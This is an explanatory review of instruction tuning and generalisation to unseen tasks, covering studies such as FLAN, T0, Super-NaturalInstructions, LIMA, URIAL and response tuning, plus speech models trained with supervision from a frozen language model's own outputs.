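# Is instruction-tuning data needed for language models to handle unseen tasks, and can a frozen model's own outputs replace it?

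## Instruction tuning, unseen tasks and supervision from a frozen model

Instruction tuning is further training of a language model on pairs of an instruction and a desired answer. It follows pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained is a base model, and one that has also been instruction-tuned is an instruct model. Developers want an instruct model to carry out requests that aren't in the tuning pairs, and to a large extent it does. Researchers disagree about how much of that ability comes from the pairs and how much the base model already had.

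Instruction-tuning pairs take a lot of work to produce. People or a stronger model must write them, and for speech each pair also needs a recording. This has led to interest in having the language model write the answers itself while it is frozen, meaning that training does not change its weights.

### Base models and instruct models

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to two models with 405 billion parameters each. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model, replies in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and held office from January 2001 to January 2009.

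Both outputs contain the right name, so this prompt exposes no gap in knowledge. The base model extends the prompt as if it were a fragment of a web page, while the instruct model answers it as a question and stops. (Tülu 3 also went through later stages of training, on human preferences and with reinforcement learning, so instruction tuning can't take all the credit for the tidy reply.)

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write the training objective for a set of *k* pairs as

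$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} -\log p_{\theta}(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{instruction}_i)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the instruction and on the answer so far. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The whole answer then has probability 0.1 and a loss of about 2.3. If training lifts the second token to 0.8, the answer's probability rises to 0.4 and the loss falls to about 0.9. Averaged over all pairs, that number is what training pushes down.

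As Lambert notes, this is the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The data are different, and the loss covers only the answer. The instruction is to the right of the bar, so the model takes it as input but isn't trained to predict it. In practice, special tokens mark where the user's turn and the answer begin, and an end-of-sequence token closes each answer, which gives the model examples of when to stop.

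The formula does not specify what the model learns from the pairs. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish two things it might learn. The first is that the text in the instruction slot is a request and not a pattern to extend, so after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" the model should not write "Give me a recipe for cake". The second is which strings are desirable answers to that request. Much of the later argument depends on whether a base model needs pairs to learn either of these.

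### What counts as an unseen task

An unseen task is a task absent from the tuning data. That sounds simple, but studies disagree about what has to be new.

The strictest way to separate training tasks from test tasks is to hold out whole categories. In *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 language tasks with written instructions. Each task *t* has an instruction *I_t* and a set of inputs and correct outputs, and a model *M* should produce *M*(*I_t*, *x*) = *y*. A task is unseen if none of its input–output instances were used to train *M*. At test time, the model's only guide to the task is *I_t*, which contains a definition and a few worked examples. They held out 12 categories, covering 154 tasks (119 of them in English), and trained on the rest, excluding any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. This left 757 training tasks for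 the English track. A model can still benefit from training tasks that resemble the test tasks, but the split removes the most obvious leakage.

Other studies draw no boundary between tasks and test on new instructions instead. Alpaca, a 2023 model from Stanford, was trained on 52,000 instructions and tested on 252 others. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) classifies such models separately from those like FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model that was trained on 38 tasks and tested on 24 different ones. A new request for a recipe is an unseen instruction even if the tuning data included a hundred recipes, so success on it is weaker evidence of generalisation than success on a new category of task.

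For a speech model, the new part of an unseen task can be the spoken input. *AzeroS* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of spoken questions to measure how well a speech model handles unseen spoken tasks. Its speech model contains an instruct model that could already answer questions of this kind in writing before any speech training. A good score therefore means that speech reaches the language model in usable form, but it is little evidence of how the language model learned to answer questions.

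None of these lines takes pretraining into account. Hewitt and colleagues point out that, for a model tuned only on poems, a recipe request lies outside the tuning data but not outside the pretraining data, and that it is hard to reason about what a corpus of ten trillion tokens covers. "Unseen" in this literature nearly always means unseen during tuning, and claims that rest on the term need that qualification.

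### Two uses of a frozen model

Researchers speak of self-generated data in two rather different situations.

In text-only work, a frozen copy of a model writes instructions, answers or both, and developers then train another copy on this text, usually after filtering it. Self-Instruct (2022) is the best-known example. Training changes the second copy's weights. That copy can gain abilities, lose them, or only change how it phrases things, and the loss above does not distinguish these outcomes.

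In speech work, the language model stays frozen throughout training. Developers give it the transcript of a recording and save its response. They then feed in the recording through an audio encoder and a small network called an adapter, and adjust the adapter until the language model assigns high probability to the response it wrote from the transcript. The error signal passes back through the language model to the adapter without changing the language model's weights. BLSP, a speech model from 2023, and the AzeroS model of Shao and colleagues are both trained this way.

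A frozen model can provide supervision without supplying a finished answer. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) trains an adapter partly by making its output resemble the language model's own vectors for the words of the transcript.

A frozen language model cannot learn new skills from this training. If the finished speech model answers a spoken question about chemistry, the language model could already have answered the typed version. Shao and colleagues therefore treat the score on typed questions as the theoretical upper bound for the spoken ones. Text-only tuning has no such built-in limit, so success with self-generated answers in speech does not guarantee success in text, or vice versa.

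### How a text model takes in speech

A speech model, in the sense that matters here, is a text language model that accepts speech as input through an audio encoder and replies in text. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, describe the common design, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$H = \mathrm{Enc}(\text{speech}), \qquad Z = \mathrm{Adp}(H), \qquad \text{next token} = \mathrm{LM}\big(Z,\ \mathrm{Emb}(\text{text})\big)$$

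The encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors *H*. It is usually an existing model, often one trained for speech recognition. The adapter maps *H* to vectors *Z* of the same size as the language model's token embeddings. The language model takes *Z* as input, together with the embedded text of any written instruction, and generates its answer one token at a time.

The adapter usually also has to shorten the sequence, because an encoder may produce far more vectors per second of speech than there are words. Some adapters do this with convolutions that move along the sequence more than one step at a time. Another popular type, the Q-Former, has a fixed number of trainable query vectors. Each query computes a weighted average over the encoder's output, so a recording of any length becomes the same number of vectors. A variant applies the queries window by window to preserve the order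 of events.

Developers often freeze both the speech encoder and the language model and train only the adapter between them. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision*, a recent example, trains a Q-Former between a frozen encoder from Whisper (OpenAI's speech recogniser) and a frozen instruct model with 8 billion parameters. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes one way to test whether the adapter's output amounts to words in the language model's vocabulary. The method finds the vocabulary token nearest to each adapter vector and checks whether the resulting string transcribes the speech, translates it or spells out its sounds.

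A competing approach, the cascade, transcribes the speech and passes the transcript to an ordinary text model. It needs no adapter or joint training, and Arora and colleagues call it a strong baseline for many tasks. They also identify three weaknesses. A transcript drops paralinguistic information, which is what speech conveys beyond the words, such as emotion, emphasis, age and accent. Sarcasm, for example, is often conveyed only by tone. Recognition errors pass into the language model, which cannot check them against the recording. Running one system after another also adds delay.

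### What the benchmarks measure

Super-NaturalInstructions scores a model's output on the held-out tasks with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. The benchmark tests generalisation across categories of task, mostly ones that language researchers had already built datasets for.

AlpacaEval gives a model and a baseline the same 805 instructions, typical of what users typed into a public demo, and a GPT-4 model judges which answer is better. The score is a win rate, so 50% means parity. Such judges favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) show that one model's win rate rose from 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones. They correct for this by fitting a regression that includes the difference in length and then setting that difference to zero, which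 narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Hewitt and colleagues use the corrected score, but their baseline is an instruction-tuned counterpart of the model under test. The base model Llama-2-7B wins 2.4% of the time against its counterpart, which suggests a large gap between base and instruction-tuned models on ordinary requests.

VoiceBench (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests models on spoken requests that cover general knowledge, instruction following and safety. A GPT model grades open answers from 1 to 5; the other parts use accuracy, rule-based format checks, or the share of harmful requests that the tested model refuses. The overall score is the mean of the parts' scores on a 100-point scale. The original paper lists seven datasets and Shao and colleagues report nine, so overall scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

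*AIR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers sound and music as well as speech. Its foundation part has about 19,000 multiple-choice questions in 19 tasks, including identifying a speaker's emotion and age, and GPT-4 marks each answer right or wrong. The chat part has about 2,000 open questions. GPT-4 scores these answers from 1 to 10 using a written description of the audio, because it could not take audio as input.

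VoiceBench rewards a system for what it gets from the words, and AIR-Bench's speech questions depend much more on the voice. The difference is plain in the scores that Shao and colleagues report for cascades and for speech models that other groups built:

| System | VoiceBench, overall | AIR-Bench, speech questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade: Whisper + Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.05 | 59.98 |
| Cascade: Whisper + GPT-4o | 87.80 | 62.80 |
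| Speech model: Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.26 | 74.57 |
| Speech model: Qwen3-Omni-30B | 85.49 | 76.50 |

The cascades do well on tasks that need only the transcript and fall behind on the others. But replacing the language model in the cascade adds almost 12 points on VoiceBench, more than the gap between the smaller cascade and either speech model. Comparing a speech model with a cascade therefore means little unless both contain similar language models. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) has a good design for this comparison. It matches each speech model with a cascade of about the same size, tunes both on the same text data, and adds a run on perfect transcripts for reference.

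VoiceBench also gives a reason to freeze the language model, since training one for speech damaged its handling of text. Chen and colleagues tested the systems on both written and spoken versions of their questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without further tuning, scored 81.43 on the written version. LLaMA-Omni, a speech model made by further tuning the same language model, scored 74.26, with the largest losses in following instructions about format.

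### Teaching, exposing or connecting

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, an early instruct version of GPT-3, says the extra training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. Its reason is that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Lambert has also long described training after pretraining as drawing out what the base model contains. He now expects that description to hold mainly for light tuning and not for frontier models, whose developers spend a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning.

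If instruction tuning teaches the ability to handle unseen tasks, then a wider range of curated tasks should keep improving results on new ones, and a model not tuned on them should fail in ways that changing the format can't fix. If tuning exposes an ability the model gained in pretraining, a small or even odd set of examples might do nearly as well. The speech work raises a third possibility, that the language model can already do the task and training only has to connect a new kind of input to it. Task data would then be unnecessary, and the model's performance on text would set the limit.

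## The case that many curated tasks teach a model to handle new ones

A model tuned on one task can do well without using the wording of the instruction. If it is tuned on a thousand tasks, each stated in words, ignoring the wording raises the training loss, because similar inputs call for different outputs depending on the instruction. The easiest way to lower the loss may then be to learn to follow instructions, and a model that has learned this can also follow instructions that were not in its training data. This is the strongest form of the view that instruction tuning teaches models to handle unseen tasks. If it is right, adding new training tasks should help much more than adding examples of old ones.

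### FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

Google researchers ran an early large test of this idea in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). They tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing language datasets, sorted into 12 clusters by type of task. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that phrase the task as an instruction. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of identifying the sentiment of one. To test a cluster, they tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the other clusters, so the name FLAN covers a family of tuned models, each missing a different cluster. They also left out closely related data. For example, the model they tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was not tuned on paraphrase data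 either.

FLAN, using the template that did best on development data, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. In a follow-up experiment that bears more directly on the argument, Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters and added seven others to the training mix one at a time. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven.

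In the other, they stripped the instructions from training. A translation example became just "The dog runs." paired with its French version, or carried only the name of its task and dataset. Both variants did substantially worse on unseen tasks than FLAN with instructions. That fits the teaching view, but the model trained on bare inputs then met full instructions for the first time at test, so an unfamiliar format may explain part of its loss. (Response tuning, which removes the instruction and the input together, is a harsher test of the same point.)

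On seven commonsense and coreference tasks framed as finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its own base model on only three. These tasks resemble pretraining so closely that instructions add little. Instruction tuning also lowered performance on unseen tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

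The small-model result did not hold for a different model. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built T0 by tuning an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model with a separate encoder and decoder. They held out four tasks at once: natural language inference, coreference resolution, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation. T0 improved on untuned T5 on all the held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Even a 3-billion-parameter version gained from tuning. Sanh and colleagues suggest this may be because T0 was pretrained differently from FLAN and its prompts varied more in length and style.

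Experiments with T0 support the importance of variety. Increasing the number of prompts per training dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets. Increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55 raised the median at each step on all five datasets tracked, but did not reliably make the model less sensitive to prompt wording. Like FLAN, T0 was weak on sentence completion. On one such dataset, HellaSwag, removing the instruction from the prompt raised T0's median from 33.65% to 57.93%.

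Super-NaturalInstructions increased the number of tasks more than tenfold. Wang and colleagues tuned T5 on its training tasks to make Tk-Instruct, giving the model a definition and two worked examples for each task. The scores below are for the held-out English tasks.

| System | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the output of a worked example | none | 28.5 |
| T5, no instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
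| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, no instruction tuning | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 tuned on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tuning on other tasks closed about 72% of the gap between untuned T5 and a T5 trained on up to 1,000 examples of each test task. That is a large transfer effect, though the T5 trained on the test tasks still scored 12 points higher. T0's low score is hard to reconcile with the view that tuning teaches a model to handle new tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0 did badly because their instructions differ greatly in style from its training prompts. If so, T0 had learned to handle one style of instruction rather than instructions in general.

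Wang and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task separately, using a 3-billion-parameter T5. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, up to all 757. Using more than 64 examples per task didn't improve scores. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, close to the 48.4 that the 3-billion-parameter model scored after training on 128.

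### Scaling to 1,836 tasks

Google then tuned PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model, on 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets in 146 categories. The tuned model, Flan-PaLM, outperformed the original by 9.4% on average, according to *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of tasks, because the tuning data also included chain-of-thought examples, in which the answer includes the reasoning behind it.

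Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, did isolate it, on smaller models. They tuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of the same collection, starting at 8 tasks and ending with all of them. Every run included the same eight familiar tasks, so that they could compare performance on those with performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects that the collection leaves out. Scores on the familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then slipped. MMLU scores kept rising log-linearly, roughly as

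$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log(\text{number of tasks})$$

and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. The formula has a discouraging side. Each doubling of the task count adds the same amount, so a gain that costs 8 new tasks at the start of the curve costs 918 at the end of it.

Longpre and colleagues warn against expecting returns beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to diversity and quality, and their comparison of collections shows why. They tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each collection and tested it on MMLU without worked examples. It scored 35.6 with Super-NaturalInstructions, which has roughly 1,600 tasks; 41.4 with the original FLAN data, which has 62; and 50.3 with the full 2022 collection. Projects count tasks differently, but not differently enough for the number of tasks to explain these scores. The 2022 collection also includes tasks that reverse existing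 examples, so that the model has to produce the question from the answer. Without these inverted tasks, the score fell from 50.3 to 41.7.

### A controlled test of diversity

In real collections, the number of tasks varies along with their quality and their overlap with pretraining, so the effects are hard to separate. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this problem by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on string rewriting. Each input has a rule *x* → *y* and a string *z*, and the correct output replaces the leftmost *x* in *z* with *y*. Given the rule "ca" → "do" and the string "scale", the model should produce "sdole". The rule serves as the instruction, and the models are tested on rules that never occurred in training.

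Zhang and colleagues fixed the training set at a million examples and varied the number of rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The switch happened abruptly at around 400 rules. A plausible explanation, which they do not test, is that a model can memorise a few hundred rules, but the general operation is easier to learn than many thousands of separate ones.

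The training rules also had to follow different patterns. When their strings all followed one pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), the model could apply new rules of that kind but scored zero on less regular ones. Adding a second pattern did not help, but mixing three did. Uneven data also hurt performance, mostly near the threshold. With 1,000 rules, performance fell steeply once a few rules took up most of the examples, while with 10,000 or more it barely fell.

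This is the cleanest evidence that diversity can produce generalisation where more examples cannot. It is weaker evidence about language models, because every "unseen task" here is the same operation with different letters, which is closer to a new instruction than to a new category of task. The model was also trained from scratch, so it had no pretrained ability for the training to expose. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with a pretrained model, Llama-2-7B, on a task deliberately chosen to be hard to find in ordinary text. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters. With few instructions, it learned only to copy the sentence when the rule did not apply, but it improved as the number of instructions grew, so the pattern also held for a pretrained model on this task.

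### Kung and Peng's objection

A model may score higher on unseen tasks without using the instructions. Kung and Peng tested this by removing information from the instructions in Super-NaturalInstructions and retraining a 770-million-parameter T5. For classification tasks, they cut each definition down to a list of the permitted labels. For most other tasks, they deleted the definition. In a separate experiment, they replaced the worked examples with ones that had the right format but the wrong answer.

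Models trained and tested with the reduced definitions did almost as well as models given the full text. Training with false examples did not noticeably hurt performance with up to 50 training instances per task, but at 200, models trained with correct examples did slightly better. The finding about definitions also held for LLaMA-7B, a larger and more recent model. Tuning with full definitions raised its classification accuracy from 4.40% to 59.19%, and tuning with reduced ones raised it to 56.61%, about 95% of the gain from full definitions.

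Kung and Peng then compared T5 with a program that picks a permitted label at random, which scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. Untuned T5 scored 12.78%, largely because only 27% of its outputs were permitted labels. After tuning on one example per task, 97% of its outputs were permitted labels and it scored 43%. This suggests that most of the early gain came from learning what an answer should look like.

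### What defenders can answer

The comparison with guessing depends on how much training the model had. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, clearly above chance. T0 scored only 34.03% on these classification tasks, below random guessing, but its score rose to 51.31% when Kung and Peng restricted its output to valid labels. So T0 had trouble with the output format but also had some skill that format does not explain. The comparison also doesn't apply to the generative tasks, which have no list of labels to guess from.

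Defenders can also object that the experiment on definitions left two worked examples in the prompt. A model can often infer the task from examples, so removing the definition may not have removed the instruction. Wang and colleagues measured how much definitions and examples overlap by training and testing a 3-billion-parameter T5 with different parts of the instruction. With two examples in place, adding the definition raised the score by 5 points, from 49.3 to 54.3. With no examples, a model given only a short task identifier scored 21.2, and one given the definition scored 45.0, about 24 points higher. The definition added less when examples were present because it was largely redundant with them.

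Another result from the same experiment complicates this reply. The model tuned only on identifiers, without definitions, scored 33.3 when it was given definitions at test time. Roughly half of the 24 points came without any training on definitions, and training on them supplied the rest, so tuning seems to have partly taught the model to use definitions and partly exposed an ability it already had. Even the gain from training on definitions may not reflect comprehension, since a definition often names the permitted labels, and this experiment does not separate the effect of knowing the labels from that of understanding the task.

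Alpaca, which was not tuned on this benchmark, depends more visibly on definitions. When Kung and Peng gave it the reduced versions at test time, its score fell from 44.40 to 34.80 on generative tasks and by about 3 points on classification tasks. They acknowledge that they tried no model above 7 billion parameters. They also acknowledge that pretrained models may already have some understanding of instructions, which supports the rival account at least as much as this one.

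The best reply is probably that a model learns to use only the parts of the prompt that vary during training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tuned two models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with prompts that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The tuned Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none in which the prompt renamed the moves. When the prompt replaced the names with numbers but the scoring still accepted the old words, the model succeeded 93% of the time, because it ignored the new names and kept answering with the old ones. Lin and colleagues then gave the moves random names in every training example. Success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and the Llama model behaved in much the same way.

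This supports the mechanism behind the teaching view, but varied prompts may have preserved an ability rather than created one. Early in the fixed-prompt training, both models mostly answered in the renamed vocabulary, but they stopped doing so as training went on. The Llama model was also already an instruct model. Varied wording didn't help with harder puzzles either. On a larger grid with two boxes, the Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% to 9%. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the varied training data raised it to 40%, so learning to read an instruction and learning to solve a harder problem seem to need different kinds of data.

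### Does the early scaling pattern still hold?

Recent evidence partly supports this case. In studies from 2025 and 2026, broader training data still helps on new tasks, usually with diminishing returns. But few researchers now count named tasks, and none of the recent studies discussed here repeats the Flan experiment on a current base model, so it is unknown whether the same log-linear curve would appear.

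The nearest successor to the task count is coverage, the range of subject matter and request types in a dataset. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, placed two million instructions on a two-dimensional map by meaning, divided the map into a grid and counted the cells that a dataset occupies. They also estimated the depth of each example from how much tuning reduces the model's loss on it and how many skills it calls for. They then tuned Llama3-8B on 36 datasets of 20,000 examples each and fitted

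$$\log L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{depth}) + \beta_2 \log(\text{coverage})$$

where *L* is the loss on held-back instructions. Both slopes were negative, meaning that more depth and more coverage went with lower loss, and together they explained over 70% of the variation. Since every dataset was the same size, quantity cannot account for that. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) reports the same pattern at the same dataset size and suggests that coverage may matter more than depth at that scale. In Wu and colleagues' study, though, the held-back instructions came from the same pool as the training data, so the result concerns new instructions much more than new categories of task.

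Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, looked for kinds of text that are common in a model's pretraining corpus but rare in its instruction data, then had a larger model rewrite such text as instruction–answer pairs. Adding these pairs raised average benchmark scores by 3.8, 1.1 and 0.9 points on three open models. OLMo gained the most, and it kept 2.1 of its 3.8 points in a control that did not increase the dataset's size. The control's gains were mostly on science exams, while its scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit formatting instructions, hardly changed. Better coverage of pretraining text seems to have helped OLMo use knowledge it already had from pretraining more than it improved the model's instruction following.

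Instruction data is no longer scarce. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses about 18 million instruction templates to turn pretraining documents into instruction data. The number of distinct templates in use grows with the number of documents to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents use only about 1.7 times as many templates. Having plenty of data hasn't solved generalisation either. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tested models on output constraints that a program can check and found that most had overfitted to a small set of familiar constraints and did poorly on new ones.

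A dataset's effect also depends on the model and the length of training, so any single scaling curve is suspect. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports fine-tuning ten base models on each of ten datasets of 1,000 examples. Some models gained from almost every dataset and others from hardly any, and two datasets that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another. *The Right Time Matters* (2024) tracked the loss on individual unseen tasks during instruction tuning and found that most of the improvement came early, before the model could have seen much of the training mix. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models build skill slowly from many tasks. With long reasoning answers, however, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that performance outside the training domain fell at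 first and later rose above the base model's level, so a short run can make tuning look worse than it is.

The clearest recent scaling results come from reinforcement learning, where the tasks are environments, programs that set problems and check the model's output. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, from sorting to Sudoku, and held out 50 for testing. Training on more environments consistently improved performance on the held-out ones. Training on all 400 also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times the compute. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly found that 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments improved a model's performance in mathematics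 more than 25,000 real coding problems did.

For agents that use software tools, the average score across four test domains in *Agent-World* (2026) rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978. Improvement was fastest between 10 and 500 environments and slowed after that. *EnvFactory* (2026) found diminishing returns much sooner, between 50 and 85 environments. The early pattern roughly holds here, since variety helps but each added environment helps less. But these models learn from rewards on their own attempts, often after earlier rounds of tuning, so the results are better evidence about the value of varied practice than about whether a base model needs curated answers.

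## The case that pretraining already supplies the ability

If instruction tuning only exposes an ability the base model already has, then a few examples, a prompt, or even training without the instructions should be enough. Researchers have tried all three since 2023, and each works to some extent.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this view its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users. To test it, they tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Human raters judged the tuned model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and tended to prefer them to those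 of a same-sized model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. On 20 prompts whose format resembled nothing in the training data, the researchers judged that 16 answers met the request. The sample is small, but the success rate is not far below the 44 out of 50 they counted on ordinary test prompts.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, prompted base models without tuning them. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and as few as three fixed question–answer examples before the user's request. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B matched or beat its instruct version on 1,000 varied instructions.

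They also compared base and tuned models token by token. They had Llama-2-7B-chat write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token the chat model chose, given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. Most of the rest were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of safety disclaimers. This evidence is limited because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model wrote. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", the text already makes clear that an answer should follow. High agreement also doesn't mean that the remaining choices are easy. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but the other 5% could still be very hard to find.

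### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues went further and tested whether a model needs to see instructions paired with answers at all. In response tuning, they replace each instruction in the LIMA data with an empty string and train the model on the answers alone, with the loss otherwise unchanged. At test time, the model receives ordinary instructions. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for this and the group's other experiments. Each comparison is against a matching model tuned on the full LIMA pairs, so 50% is parity.

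| What Hewitt and colleagues did to the base model | Training examples | Llama-2-7B (%) | OLMo-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Response tuning on LIMA answers | 1,030 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Tuning on maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Tuning on poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Tuning on short Python programs | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Tuning on recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Tuning on chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
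| Three hand-written rules, no training | 0 | 24.4 | not tested |

Response tuning closes most of the gap between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and it still does when two possible hints are removed from the training data. The first is the tags that mark each turn, which contain the words "user" and "assistant" and might hint at a conversation. With "A" and "B" in their place, Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time against its instruction-tuned version. The second is that 99 of the training answers open by rephrasing the question, which reveals part of the instruction. After GPT-4 rewrote those openings, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before, though it varied more from run to run. OLMo is the cleaner test because its developers did not deliberately include instruction data in its pretraining.

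### The response-ranking test

To explain how this could work, Hewitt and colleagues checked whether base models already link instructions to their answers. They took two unrelated pairs from the Alpaca data and asked whether

$$p_{\theta}(\text{right answer} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_{\theta}(\text{another instruction's answer} \mid \text{instruction})$$

Base Llama-2-7B passes 80.4% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The version tuned on LIMA pairs passes 77.4% of the time. For OLMo, the figures are 74.5% for the base model and 74.3% for the tuned one. So tuning on pairs did not strengthen the link.

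A model can pass this test and still not answer, because both probabilities in the inequality may be tiny. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" a base model gives the right recipe a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, an answer about tax law 10⁻⁷⁰, and the line "Give me a recipe for cake" 10⁻⁸. The model passes because the recipe is far more likely than the tax answer, but it will write the line about cake. Response tuning could change this without showing the model which answer goes with which instruction. If it makes every answer-like text 10⁴⁵ times as likely, the recipe rises to 10⁻⁵ and overtakes the cake line, while the tax answer reaches only 10⁻²⁵.

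However, a model could often pass this test by matching subject matter, because the competing answer belongs to a random other instruction. A text about mascarpone, for example, fits a question about tiramisu better than a text about income tax does. The test never compares a correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question. It also uses the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every added token, so answer length may explain some of the failures. The result is good evidence that pretraining links requests to relevant text, but it only weakly supports the claim that the base model could solve the task.

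### Tuning on a single narrow task

Response tuning still shows the model what a good general answer looks like. Hewitt and colleagues therefore tuned models on answers that would be wrong for almost any other request. Each prompt in the poetry data is "Write a poem called" followed by a title, and the response is the poem. The maths data come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. If tuning worked by teaching a distribution of good answers, a poetry-tuned model should reply to everything in verse.

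Models tuned on one narrow task mostly don't carry its style over to unrelated instructions. When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry-tuned model explained in prose that the names come from geographical features or early settlers. The maths-tuned model also replied in prose, but it tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as GSM8K solutions do. The closer an instruction was to a maths problem, the more its whole reply followed GSM8K's style. Narrow tuning seems to change the model's behaviour on instructions close to the training task, and to leave it answering others in a general way that neither the base model nor the training data displayed.

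This counts against the view that variety teaches a model to follow instructions. The string-rewriting models of Zhang and colleagues, which had no pretraining, never generalised from fewer than 300 rules. Here, training on a single task raises Llama-2-7B from 2.4% to nearly 24%, and the difference is probably due to what Llama had already learned in pretraining.

Chess is the exception. Each input gives the two players' ratings and each output is a list of moves, and a model tuned on this data answers almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happens because chess games begin with one of very few moves, which the model learns to produce with great confidence. It may also matter that the chess data contain no requests and no ordinary prose. Either way, the result shows that not all tuning makes a model follow instructions.

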